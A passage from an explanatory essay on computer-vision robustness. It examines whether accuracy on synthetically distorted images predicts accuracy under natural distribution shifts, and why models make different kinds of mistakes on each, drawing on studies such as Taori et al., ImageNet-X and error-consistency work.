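| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
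| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on renditions by more than 10 points and left the error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged. Adversarial training has the smallest gap between the two errors in the table but also the highest error on renditions, so the gap alone would be a bad guide for choosing a model.

Taori and colleagues added these models to their own tests and confirmed the result. The ResNet-50 with both methods had an effective robustness of 14.2 points on distortions and 10.2 on ImageNet-R, but −0.08 on ImageNetV2. DeepAugment also gave no benefit on ObjectNet. Across all models, the correlation between results on distortions and on ImageNet-R was only 0.35, but it was 0.76 among models that used a robustness method other than adversarial training.

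*The Many Faces of Robustness* presents its results as clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness methods can't help with natural shifts, and they do refute the hypothesis in that general form. But most of the gain was on renditions, which differ from photographs largely in texture, and DeepAugment changes texture too. The same researchers found much less benefit for classifiers trained to recognise 20 types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shop fronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. Error rates roughly doubled on pictures from France, and no augmentation method helped much. French shops have different architecture and designs, and distorting the texture of the training pictures doesn't supply examples of these.

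Blur is a simpler case because natural blur closely resembles computed blur. The researchers report that performance on computed blur does track performance on the 1,000 photographs in Real Blurry Images.

### The knee in the ImageNet-A results

Accuracy on most natural test sets rises linearly with accuracy on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A the plot has a sharp bend, or "knee", at ResNet-50's accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the score expected from guessing among 200 classes. For models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

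The bend arises because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Weaker networks tend to fail on the same photographs, while stronger ones recognise many of them. A single line would fit the data badly, so the team fitted separate lines on either side of the bend. After this correction, they found no correlation between effective robustness on distortions and on ImageNet-A.

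We should therefore be careful with claims that a method greatly improves accuracy on ImageNet-A. If a method raises a model from just below ResNet-50's accuracy to a few points above it, we should expect a jump on ImageNet-A even if the method doesn't specifically help with natural shifts. Filtering this way can produce a test that is very hard for one generation of models and much easier for the next.

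### Studies that found closer agreement

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) compared 39 models on 23 measures of robustness, including ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and video frames. All the measures ranked the models in much the same order. They also agreed closely with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so their agreement with each other does not necessarily contradict Taori and colleagues.

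The researchers sorted the models into 12 groups by training method and design. They then trained a simple statistical classifier to guess a model's group from its ImageNet accuracy, and checked whether adding robustness scores improved the guesses. Most scores helped very little. The most useful ones came from separately collected photographs or videos rather than from altered ImageNet photographs.

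In the same study, average robustness had a correlation of 0.73 with transfer performance, meaning how well a model adapts to new tasks from 1,000 labelled examples. Subtracting ImageNet accuracy from robustness reduced the correlation to 0.12. This comparison concerns new tasks rather than natural shifts, but adjusting for accuracy matters whenever both scores depend on general skill.

Djolonga and colleagues also report that more data and longer training reduce errors on all their shifted sets. Enlarging the initial training set from 1 million to 13 million images and training for ten times as many steps cut a large ResNet's error rates on shifted images by a relative 20–30%. But such a model isn't necessarily more robust than its accuracy predicts. In Taori and colleagues' list, a ResNet with the same design and the same kind of initial training has an effective robustness of −1.35 points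 on ImageNetV2.

Laugros and colleagues took a more constructive approach and tried to choose distortions that predict natural shifts better. They began with 40 distortions and measured how far training on one helps with another. Let $R^m_c$ be model $m$'s accuracy on distortion $c$ divided by its accuracy on undistorted images. Model $m_1$ trains on distortion $c_1$, model $m_2$ on $c_2$, and model 0 on neither. The overlap between the distortions is

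$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}} + \frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

For example, suppose training on blur raises a model's ratio on blurred images by 0.10, while training on noise raises that same ratio by 0.04. The fraction for blur is then 0.04/0.10, or 0.4. If the fraction for noise is 0.2, the overlap is the average of the two fractions, 0.3.

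The researchers grouped distortions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. Across 21 models, robustness to two distortions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for distortions from different categories. A test with five kinds of noise and one colour change therefore mostly measures resistance to noise.

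They then built thousands of test collections and correlated each with five natural sets. Collections of six distortions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they covered two categories and 0.72 if they covered all six. Larger collections, with three distortions from each category, averaged 0.75. Unbalanced collections did worse. Two older benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P (which measures how often a model's answer changes as a distortion slowly changes), averaged no more than about 0.70.

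The improvement is modest and doesn't hold for every natural set. On ImageNetV2, the older benchmarks had correlations of at least 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the new collections, and Laugros and colleagues don't know why.

The reason may be how they measure robustness. They use the plain drop in accuracy from ordinary to shifted images, and note that this is fair only if the models have similar accuracy on ordinary images. They say their models do. But in Taori and colleagues' tests, models of the same types range in accuracy on ordinary images from about 62% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to 84% for a ResNeXt trained on Instagram pictures. On average, distortions lowered accuracy by 35 points for an ordinary ResNet-18 but only 21 for this ResNeXt. If the more accurate models also lose less on ImageNetV2, the two drops will correlate even if nothing more specific connects them.

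The plain drop in accuracy is even more misleading on ImageNet-A. A model below the knee gets almost nothing right there, so its drop nearly equals its ordinary accuracy. Among such models, a worse one would therefore have a smaller drop and appear more robust.

### Street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Agnihotri and colleagues studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They used models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in and around Germany. They tested these models on Cityscapes test images altered with the 15 standard distortions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night.

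The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU). A class's intersection over union is the number of pixels in both its predicted and true regions divided by the number in at least one of them, and mIoU is the average over classes. A perfect prediction scores 1.

The average score on distorted images had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on ACDC. A model's worst score on any of the 15 distortions correlated slightly better. The researchers call the relationship "very strong" and conclude that distortions can replace photographs taken in real bad weather for comparing models. That goes too far even on their own figures, since a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation between models unexplained. The results for particular conditions are also very uneven:

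| Distortion | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The paper lists 26 combinations of network design and image-processing backbone for Cityscapes. If all of them were compared, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. The snow result is fairly secure, but the study can't establish whether computed fog is a mediocre predictor of real fog or a useless one. Many of the models also share components, so the true uncertainty is larger.

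### Does clean accuracy explain the conflict?

Agnihotri and colleagues don't control for clean accuracy, the score on undistorted images. They compare raw mIoU on distorted images with raw mIoU under natural shifts, and their models range from U-Net, published in 2015, to networks from 2023. A newer model may do better in both simulated and real snow simply because it is better at segmentation.

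We can calculate how much this could matter. Let $x$ be the score on distorted images, $y$ the score on real bad weather and $z$ the clean score. The correlation that remains between $x$ and $y$ after allowing for $z$ is the partial correlation

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

If the clean score correlated at 0.87 with each of the other two scores, the product of those correlations would be 0.76, and almost none of the relationship between the other two would remain after controlling for the clean score. If it correlated at 0.6 with each, the partial correlation would still be 0.62. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report these correlations, so their result is compatible with either case.

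There is some evidence that clean accuracy matters in segmentation. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study of 76 segmentation models, finds that a model's clean score and its worst score on the 15 distortions tend to rise together. The relationship isn't perfect, and one older design, DeepLabV3, does poorly on distorted images. The study also finds that transformers, a newer type of network, cope better with distortions than the older convolutional networks. So the correlation in the street-scene study could also come from a general difference between old and new designs, even if distortion scores couldn't distinguish between two transformers.

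ImageNetV2 provides better evidence, because different researchers have analysed it with and without the adjustment. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy and found correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9 between distortions and ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues used effective robustness and found 0.24. The two teams tested different models and partly different distortions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the adjustment. But ImageNetV2 is the natural set on which ordinary accuracy almost fully predicts a model's accuracy, so we would expect the adjustment to remove the most there.

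A similar disagreement arose over video. Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video frames and accuracy under colour distortions. When Taori and colleagues used effective robustness, they found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. They attribute the difference partly to clean accuracy and partly to having checked their frames more carefully.

A developer who only wants to pick the best of several finished models can use raw scores, since it doesn't matter why that model is better. But ordinary test accuracy might work just as well. A researcher who claims that a training method makes models robust needs to measure effective robustness, because otherwise a general improvement in accuracy would count as evidence for the claim.

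### Does physical resemblance explain it?

Another possibility is that coping with distortions predicts coping only with natural shifts that resemble them. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet contain new scenes and poses, which blur and noise filters don't imitate, while ACDC contains real fog and snow. The low correlation in 2020 and the high one in 2025 could then both be correct for the images tested.

Several results fit this explanation. Performance on computed blur predicts performance on real blur, and the same holds for snow, but no augmentation method helped much with shop fronts in another country. Performance on distorted images also predicted effective robustness on single video frames ($r = 0.61$ and 0.52 for the two video sets) much better than on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. This may be because video frames often contain motion blur and compression damage, although Taori and colleagues leave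 the reason open.

The weather results don't fit it so well. Frost had a higher correlation with real fog than computed fog did. The frost distortion lays a partly transparent picture of ice over the image, and the researchers suggest that a network may respond to this overlay much as it does to real fog. Computed snow looks quite different from real snow to people, but it had the highest correlation of all. So what looks similar to us isn't a reliable guide to what is similar for a network. The poor result for night is less puzzling, because the standard brightness distortion makes images lighter.

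Clean accuracy could also explain some of these differences. If scores on frost follow clean accuracy more closely than scores on computed fog do, frost will better predict almost any other score, including the one for real fog. Separating the explanations would require predicting the ACDC scores and the scores on each distortion from clean accuracy, then correlating the residuals. If computed snow still predicted real snow better than it predicted night, that would be good evidence that the resemblance between a distortion and a natural condition matters.

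The evidence for clean accuracy is currently stronger, because the correlations on several data sets fall sharply when adjusted for it. Resemblance probably matters too, since the adjusted correlations vary widely between natural shifts.

### Models trained on web-scale data

The ImageNet results from 2020 and 2021 mostly come from models trained on about a million labelled photographs, but the main exceptions to the usual line were models trained on far larger collections. ResNeXt models trained on Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.3 to 1.6 points on ImageNetV2, and the best model with extra data reached 29.1 on ImageNet-R.

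More data didn't always help. A ResNet-101 trained on Google's collection of 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2. When Taori and colleagues reduced the ImageNet training set by a factor of up to 32, or cut its classes from 1,000 to 125, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. They suggest that the variety or labelling of the images may matter more than their number. The gains on ImageNet-R may have come from the drawings and paintings on Instagram, which the makers of ImageNet tried to exclude from their dataset.

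These figures are now historical, and they don't show whether coping with distortions predicts coping with natural shifts in models trained on billions of web images. The 2025 street-scene results don't either, because those models learned segmentation from the 2,975 training images in Cityscapes. Web collections also contain many blurred and compressed pictures, so the standard distortions may no longer be new to models trained on them.

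Effective robustness becomes harder to interpret for web-trained models. The line $\beta$ comes from models trained only on ImageNet, whose training data closely resembles the ImageNet test set. For a web-trained model, that test set is also a shift. Suppose such a model scores 76% on both ImageNet and a natural set where the line predicts 65%. Its effective robustness is 11 points, but it could have earned them by handling natural shifts well or by never learning the peculiarities of ImageNet that raise other models' scores there. To repeat the 2020 comparison, researchers would need to fit a new line to models trained on the same web data, with a test set from that data as the baseline.

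## Why do distorted and natural images draw different mistakes?

A model that copes with blur may still fail on an overturned chair, possibly because the two images cause errors in different ways. Blur changes the signals inside a network in much the same way whatever the image shows. An overturned chair may produce fairly ordinary signals, but few training photographs show a chair from that side. The wrong answers can differ too. Well-known networks from the mid-2010s gave most images the same few labels under heavy noise, while a strong network from 2022 mostly confused closely related classes on ordinary photographs.

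### How noise and blur shift a network's activations

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional. The first layer scans the image with many small filters, and each filter responds to one pattern, such as a vertical edge. The strengths of a filter's responses, called activations, form a map of where its pattern occurs. Later layers apply their own filters to these maps and respond to larger patterns, such as chair legs.

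Noise adds small, sharp changes in brightness everywhere, so an edge filter responds even to a blank wall. Blur weakens real edges, so the same filter responds less. In both cases, the later layers receive activations outside the range they were trained on, although a person can still recognize the object.

Many convolutional networks include a step called batch normalisation, which keeps activations in a standard range. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a filter's activations and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

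$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

After training, the network normally keeps using the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of the training images. Suppose these are 2 and 1 for an edge filter, and noise raises the true values to 5 and 2. An average activation on a noisy image is then 5, which the network converts to 3 instead of 0. The later layers then receive, almost everywhere, a signal that would normally mean an unusually strong edge.

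Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested how much this mismatch matters in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. They replaced the stored means and standard deviations with values computed from the test images and changed nothing else in the network. The correction needs no labels. The table shows its effect on ResNet-50.

| Test set | Error before | Error after |
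|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one distortion at a time | 60.8% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet-C, distortions mixed together | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| ObjectNet | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| ImageNetV2 | – | No improvement |
| ImageNet-A | Above 99% | Above 99% |

The gain on ImageNet-C doesn't require many images. With only eight, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6%, compared with 50.7% when the team used all 50,000. For small numbers of images, they averaged the stored mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of the $n$ test images:

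$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t.$$

A larger $N$ gives the stored value more weight, and the same formula applies to the variance. With $N = 16$, even a single image helped a little. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a very similar gain for ResNet-50, from 39.2% to 48.7%.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that distorted images still contain the patterns a network relies on. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, they think the main problem is that the network learned to rely on the wrong patterns. The results only partly support the conclusion about distortions. The paper suggests that changes in mean and variance can explain most of the accuracy lost to distortion, but correcting for these changes recovers less than a third of it. ResNet-50 labels about 76% of undistorted photographs correctly.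 Distortions lower that by about 37 points, and the correction recovers fewer than 12 of them.

The control experiment with mixed distortions makes the small gains on natural sets harder to interpret. Every image in it is distorted, yet the correction hardly helps, because it works only if the images in a batch share the same shift. Each ObjectNet photograph could shift the activations in its own way, and this test would miss it. Correcting for one photograph at a time would be a better test. The results do make it unlikely that a shift common to the whole set causes most of the errors on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R falls in between, perhaps because drawings and paintings share some visual style.

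The shift also reaches well beyond the early layers. In ResNet-50, the team found the largest differences in the early and late downsampling layers, which shrink the feature maps. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that features that stay reliable under Gaussian noise and fog become rarer in deeper layers. So a disturbance that begins in simple edge filters may do much of its damage in deeper layers.

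Networks trained on far more data may not have this problem. Correcting for the shift in mean and variance lowered the summary error score of a ResNeXt trained only on ImageNet from 66.6% to 56.7%. When the same design was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the correction barely changed the score, from 51.7% to 51.6%. This 2020 result suggests that the shift depends on the training data as well as on the distortion.

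### Fine detail and broad shapes

Distortions also differ in which spatial frequencies they damage. Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. The gradual change from a bright window to a dark corner has a low frequency, while the weave of a chair seat has a high one. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies that add up to the original.

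Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used it to compare distortions. They subtracted each original image $X$ from its distorted copy $C(X)$ and applied a filter $H$ that keeps only high frequencies. The share of the change that lies in the high frequencies is

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X) - X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X) - X\rVert^2}.$$

Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it adds much more fine detail than a photograph normally has. Many blurs remove or change fine detail, whereas fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low frequencies.

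The researchers then trained several versions of ResNet-50. One version learned from images with added Gaussian noise. Two others had a filter in front, which removed the high frequencies in one version and only the very lowest in the other. The table gives their accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over five severities for each distortion.

| Version of ResNet-50 | No distortion | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
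|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 44.9% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| Trained with noise | 74.3% | 69.6% | 52.9% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| High frequencies removed | 70.8% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| Lowest frequencies removed | 75.0% | 39.8% | 44.1% | 64.6% | 49.1% |

Training with noise raised accuracy on noisy images by about 25 points but lowered it on foggy ones by about 10. The filter results may explain this. When a filter removes fine detail, the network can't depend on it, so noise and blur do less harm, but the network depends more on the broad patterns that fog washes out. Removing the lowest frequencies had the opposite effect on all four distortions.

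Networks can also use detail that people hardly notice. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on images stripped of nearly everything except very fine detail. Accuracy on ImageNet still exceeded 50%, although people could barely see what remained. A network that uses such detail may fail when noise covers it, even if a person can still recognize the picture easily.

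Frequency doesn't explain every result. The team made a "fog noise" with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. Accuracy on the most severe version of the real fog distortion fell from 74% to 46%. The researchers suspect that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs carry so much of their information in the low frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies that affect a network most depend on its data set, training method and architecture, so the same blur can harm one network much more than another.

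Frequency is a less promising explanation for many natural shifts. An overturned chair has roughly the same mixture of broad shapes and fine detail as an upright one. If a network recognises only the upright chair, the cause is probably how the parts are arranged or what surrounds them.

### Distortions that resemble training images

Developers often alter training images at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. This practice, called augmentation, affects which distortions a network can handle, even if developers leave the test distortions out of training.

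Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how closely augmentations resemble distortions. They describe a change $t$ by its average effect on the last hidden layer of a network, whose output for image $x$ is $\hat{f}(x)$:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big].$$

The distance between an augmentation method and a distortion is then

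$$d = \min_{a \in A}\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the changes that the method produces and $c$ stands for random versions of the distortion. The formula uses the closest change rather than the average one because a few similar training images can be enough. When the researchers trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, it handled impulse noise well until the share of noisy images was almost zero.

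Researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 standard distortions, the rank correlation between error and the distance from the training alterations to the distortion was above 0.6, so networks trained on more similar alterations usually made fewer mistakes. For example, overlaying copies of an image shifted sideways produces something like motion blur, and training on such images reduced mistakes on motion-blurred images.

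ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$ tests whether popular augmentation methods work more generally, using ten distortions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. The two sets are about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Augmentation of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
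| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost nearly all its advantage. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix kept more than half of its advantage, so some of what models learn from it carries over. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new set, which makes it less likely that the set is simply harder.

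As with computed snow, how alike two distortions look to people is a poor guide to how alike they are for a network. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a network on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and tested it on uniform noise, which makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker. The two look much alike to people, but the network's accuracy on uniform noise was close to chance. An error on a noisy chair may therefore reveal more about the noise in the training images than about how the network recognises chairs.

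### What goes wrong in natural photographs

Researchers have to inspect undistorted photographs to find out why models mislabel them. For *ImageNet-X* (2022), Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues asked trained annotators to compare each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with three typical photographs of its class, the ones ResNet-50 labelled correctly with the most confidence. The annotators marked which of 16 factors set the photograph apart, such as pose, background, texture or an object blocking the view. They also described the difference in words, and the researchers used these descriptions to select one main factor per image.

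For each factor, the researchers calculated an error ratio:

$$\frac{1 - \mathrm{acc}(\text{factor})}{1 - \mathrm{acc}} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{factor})}.$$

A Vision Transformer with 84% accuracy was wrong about twice as often on images where the factor was texture, a blocked object or an unusual subcategory (such as a different breed) as on images in general. The ratios were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it mislabelled about a third of these images, compared with 16% overall.

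Across 209 models, images that differed mainly in pose or background were comparatively easy. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that such factors were about as common in a sample of training photographs as in the validation set. The training set contains many dogs in poses that differ from the typical one, such as facing left, but far fewer overturned chairs. Pose probably causes many mistakes only when it falls outside the range in the training photographs. ResNet-50's high error rate on ObjectNet is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because ObjectNet changes more than pose.

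Label errors also affect the error ratios. ImageNet's original labels are less accurate on images with the factors that models handle worst, so some apparent mistakes on unusual breeds may be correct answers. Augmentation can also affect errors on natural images in unexpected ways. Random colour changes during training made models better at images with unusual colours or brightness but worse at images with unusual poses.

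Misleading backgrounds are easier to see in ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. A network can learn these links because each photograph comes with one label and nothing to indicate which part it describes. The researchers also found networks applying concepts too broadly, such as labelling tricycles as bicycles and digital clocks as calculators. They based these observations on tens of thousands of candidate images but didn't count how often each kind of mistake occurred. Such counts would be of limited use anyway, because the researchers chose the dataset's 200 classes so that confusing any two would be a glaring error, which means that mistaking one terrier for another can't appear as a typical mistake.

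### How common each kind of mistake is

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) counted the mistakes of ViT-3B, a transformer with three billion parameters and 89.5% accuracy on ImageNet. They used 20,000 validation photographs for which an earlier panel had listed all the labels it considered valid, since about a fifth of ImageNet photographs have more than one. ViT-3B appeared to make 676 mistakes even when any of the listed labels counted as correct.

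Five reviewers then checked each answer. In 298 cases, the answer was correct or unclear, or the original label was at fault. For example, a photograph labelled "tape player" also showed a cassette. The reviewers sorted the remaining 378 mistakes by cause. They did the same for the mistakes of Greedy Soups, a more accurate model, and for a sample of ViT-3B's errors on ImageNetV2.

| Kind of mistake | Example | ViT-3B on ImageNet | Greedy Soups on ImageNet | ViT-3B on ImageNetV2 |
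|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes confused | A kuvasz labelled as a Great Pyrenees (both are large white dogs) | 242 (64.0%) | 172 (69.1%) | 35 (66.0%) |
| Object not among the 1,000 classes | A chinchilla labelled as a hamster | 54 (14.3%) | 26 (10.4%) | 5 (9.4%) |
| Misleading context | A desk with a screen and mouse labelled as a desktop computer | 52 (13.8%) | 32 (12.9%) | 8 (15.1%) |
| Atypical example of its class | A stove labelled as a hamper | 30 (7.9%) | 19 (7.6%) | 5 (9.4%) |

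(The paper gives percentages, from which the counts follow.)

Confusing similar classes was by far the most common mistake. Some rarer mistakes clearly came from the training data. ViT-3B labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel, and the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. It also labelled a picture without a dishwasher as "dishwasher", and eight of the ten most similar training images showed piles of dishes with no dishwasher in view.

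The reviewers found no significant difference between the kinds of mistake on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so a mild natural shift may produce more of the same kinds of mistake rather than new kinds. However, with a sample of 53, they could have detected only a large difference. The categories are also somewhat subjective, because the five reviewers defined them after looking at many of the mistakes, and some images could belong in more than one.

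### Do the wrong answers pile up on a few classes?

ViT-3B's mistakes are spread across many pairs of classes. Vasudevan and colleagues counted 481 confusions between a predicted class and a valid one, and most pairs appeared only once or twice. The two most frequent pairs, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, appeared five times each. Retraining a network on a few troublesome classes would therefore fix only a small share of the mistakes.

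Strong distortions had a very different effect on older networks. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and three networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on 12 kinds of altered images from 16 broad classes, such as dog, chair and bottle. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on a class. The researchers measured how evenly each person or network used the 16 answers. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that name class $i$, the entropy of the answers is

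$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy of a network's answers is 4 bits if all 16 answers are equally common and 0 if every answer is the same. A network that answers "bottle" for 90% of images and divides the rest equally among the other classes has an entropy of about 0.9 bits.

People used the classes roughly evenly at all levels of distortion, while the networks' outputs became increasingly concentrated on a few classes as the distortions grew stronger. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle". Under phase noise, which scrambles the positions of the waves that make up an image, it favoured "dog" and "bird". The frequency of these classes in the training data explains only part of this. The favoured class also changed with the type of distortion, so the networks didn't have a single default class.

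All three networks became more confident again at some of the higher levels of uniform noise. The researchers tried to spread out the answers of a similar network, ResNet-50, by sampling each answer from the network's own probabilities. At one moderate noise level, matching the human spread this way reduced the network's accuracy to below 10%, while people were right about 75% of the time.

At the strongest distortions, the even spread of human answers doesn't show that people still recognise anything. The researchers told participants to guess if they were unsure, and someone who sees only noise may click on different classes for variety.

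The shift in activations could plausibly explain the collapse. If noise pushes the activations of every image in the same direction, many images could fall in the region that the network labels "bottle". Natural photographs vary in many directions, so their errors would be spread across many classes. Researchers could test this by measuring the spread of answers before and after the batch-normalisation correction.

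### Where the contrast breaks down

Mild distortion causes little or no collapse. People and networks performed similarly on greyscale images and on images with reversed colours. When a test has the same number of images in each class, any system that gets nearly everything right must also give each answer about equally often.

Many mistakes on mildly distorted images are probably ones the network would have made without the distortion. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, ResNet-50 mislabelled 24% of undistorted photographs and 30% of brightened ones. If it kept all its original mistakes, they would make up nearly four fifths of its mistakes on the brightened images. It mislabelled 55% of images with Gaussian noise, so the original mistakes could make up at most 43% of its mistakes on those.

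Strong distortion doesn't always cause a collapse either. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on the distortions themselves, the entropy of the networks' answers stayed close to 4 bits, even when strong noise kept accuracy low. The collapse therefore depends on whether the distortion is new to the network, and it may be weaker in models trained on web collections.

Mistakes on natural images don't always fall on related classes either. For a series of ImageNet-A photographs of a swimming alligator, a network's answers included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Vasudevan and colleagues judged 41% of ViT-3B's mistakes to be "major", meaning that a person who knows the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the network labelled a piece of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

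The two sets of wrong answers are hard to compare, mainly because the studies used different lists of labels. With 1,000 classes, mistaking one breed of dog for another is an error, and such errors make up most of ViT-3B's total. With 16 classes, both breeds count as "dog", so the same mistake isn't counted. The 2018 study therefore couldn't have found the most common mistake on natural images, even if distorted images produce it too. Comparison is also difficult because ViT-3B is much larger and more accurate than the three older networks. A fair comparison would test the same network on both kinds of image, with the same list of labels and at similar error rates.

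## Do models share errors in the same way on both kinds of data?

Different neural networks tend to fail on the same images, both on distorted pictures and on ordinary photographs. They may still process images differently, because some images are hard for any classifier. In the 2025 study that introduced MA and CLES, Xu and colleagues computed the same scores on 14 sets of distorted images and three natural sets, then checked which scores best reflected the similarity of the networks' internal activations. EC did better than MA on most distorted sets, but MA did much better on ImageNet-A, one of the natural sets. The sets also differ in other ways, such as the number of classes, which could explain the reversal just as well as distortion could.

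### Agreement on ordinary photographs

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) investigated why the ImageNet test photographs were still useful after years of reuse. Researchers who keep choosing models by their score on the same photographs may end up with models that do well only on those photographs. This risk is smaller if the models make mostly the same mistakes.

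The team compared 66 ImageNet models in 2,145 pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs. Models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would have done so on 62%. These averages correspond to an error consistency (EC) of about 0.6.

The team found similar agreement on CIFAR-10. Twenty network designs, picked at random from an automated search, had a mean accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of the images. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 93.8%, so EC is again about 0.6.

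Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, tested what makes two networks disagree. They trained versions of ResNet-18 that mostly differed in one respect at a time, such as the starting weights, the order of the training images or the learning rate. Two versions learned from separate halves of the training photographs. They also trained a network with a different design, DenseNet-121. EC was around 0.7 in every case, and changing the design made about as little difference as allowing small random variations in the graphics card's arithmetic.

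Networks agree about as much on out-of-distribution images as on ImageNet, or slightly less. Meding and colleagues cite earlier error consistency values of 0.48, 0.62 and 0.67 between convolutional networks on three out-of-distribution sets. The comparison is only rough because the networks, labels and accuracies differ from those in the ImageNet experiments.

ImageNet-A is a more extreme example of shared failure. Hendrycks and colleagues chose its photographs from those that ResNet-50 got wrong and used no other network in the selection, but DenseNet-121 labels only about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes correctly. If the two networks' errors were unrelated, DenseNet-121 would have done far better on ImageNet-A.

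Agreement also tends to change with accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of networks agree on ordinary images and on shifted ones. Across many networks and test sets, the two rates follow a straight line with largely the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. The paper doesn't claim that this always holds. But where it does, lower agreement on a shifted set may reflect only lower accuracy, so it isn't a reliable sign that the networks have begun to use different strategies.

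### Photographs that every model gets right or wrong

Why do such different networks agree so much? Mania and colleagues considered a simple explanation. Suppose some photographs are so easy that every model labels them correctly, and the models make unrelated mistakes on the rest. Let $h$ be the share of harder photographs and $e$ the error rate on them. The overall error rate is then $he$, and two models agree on the share

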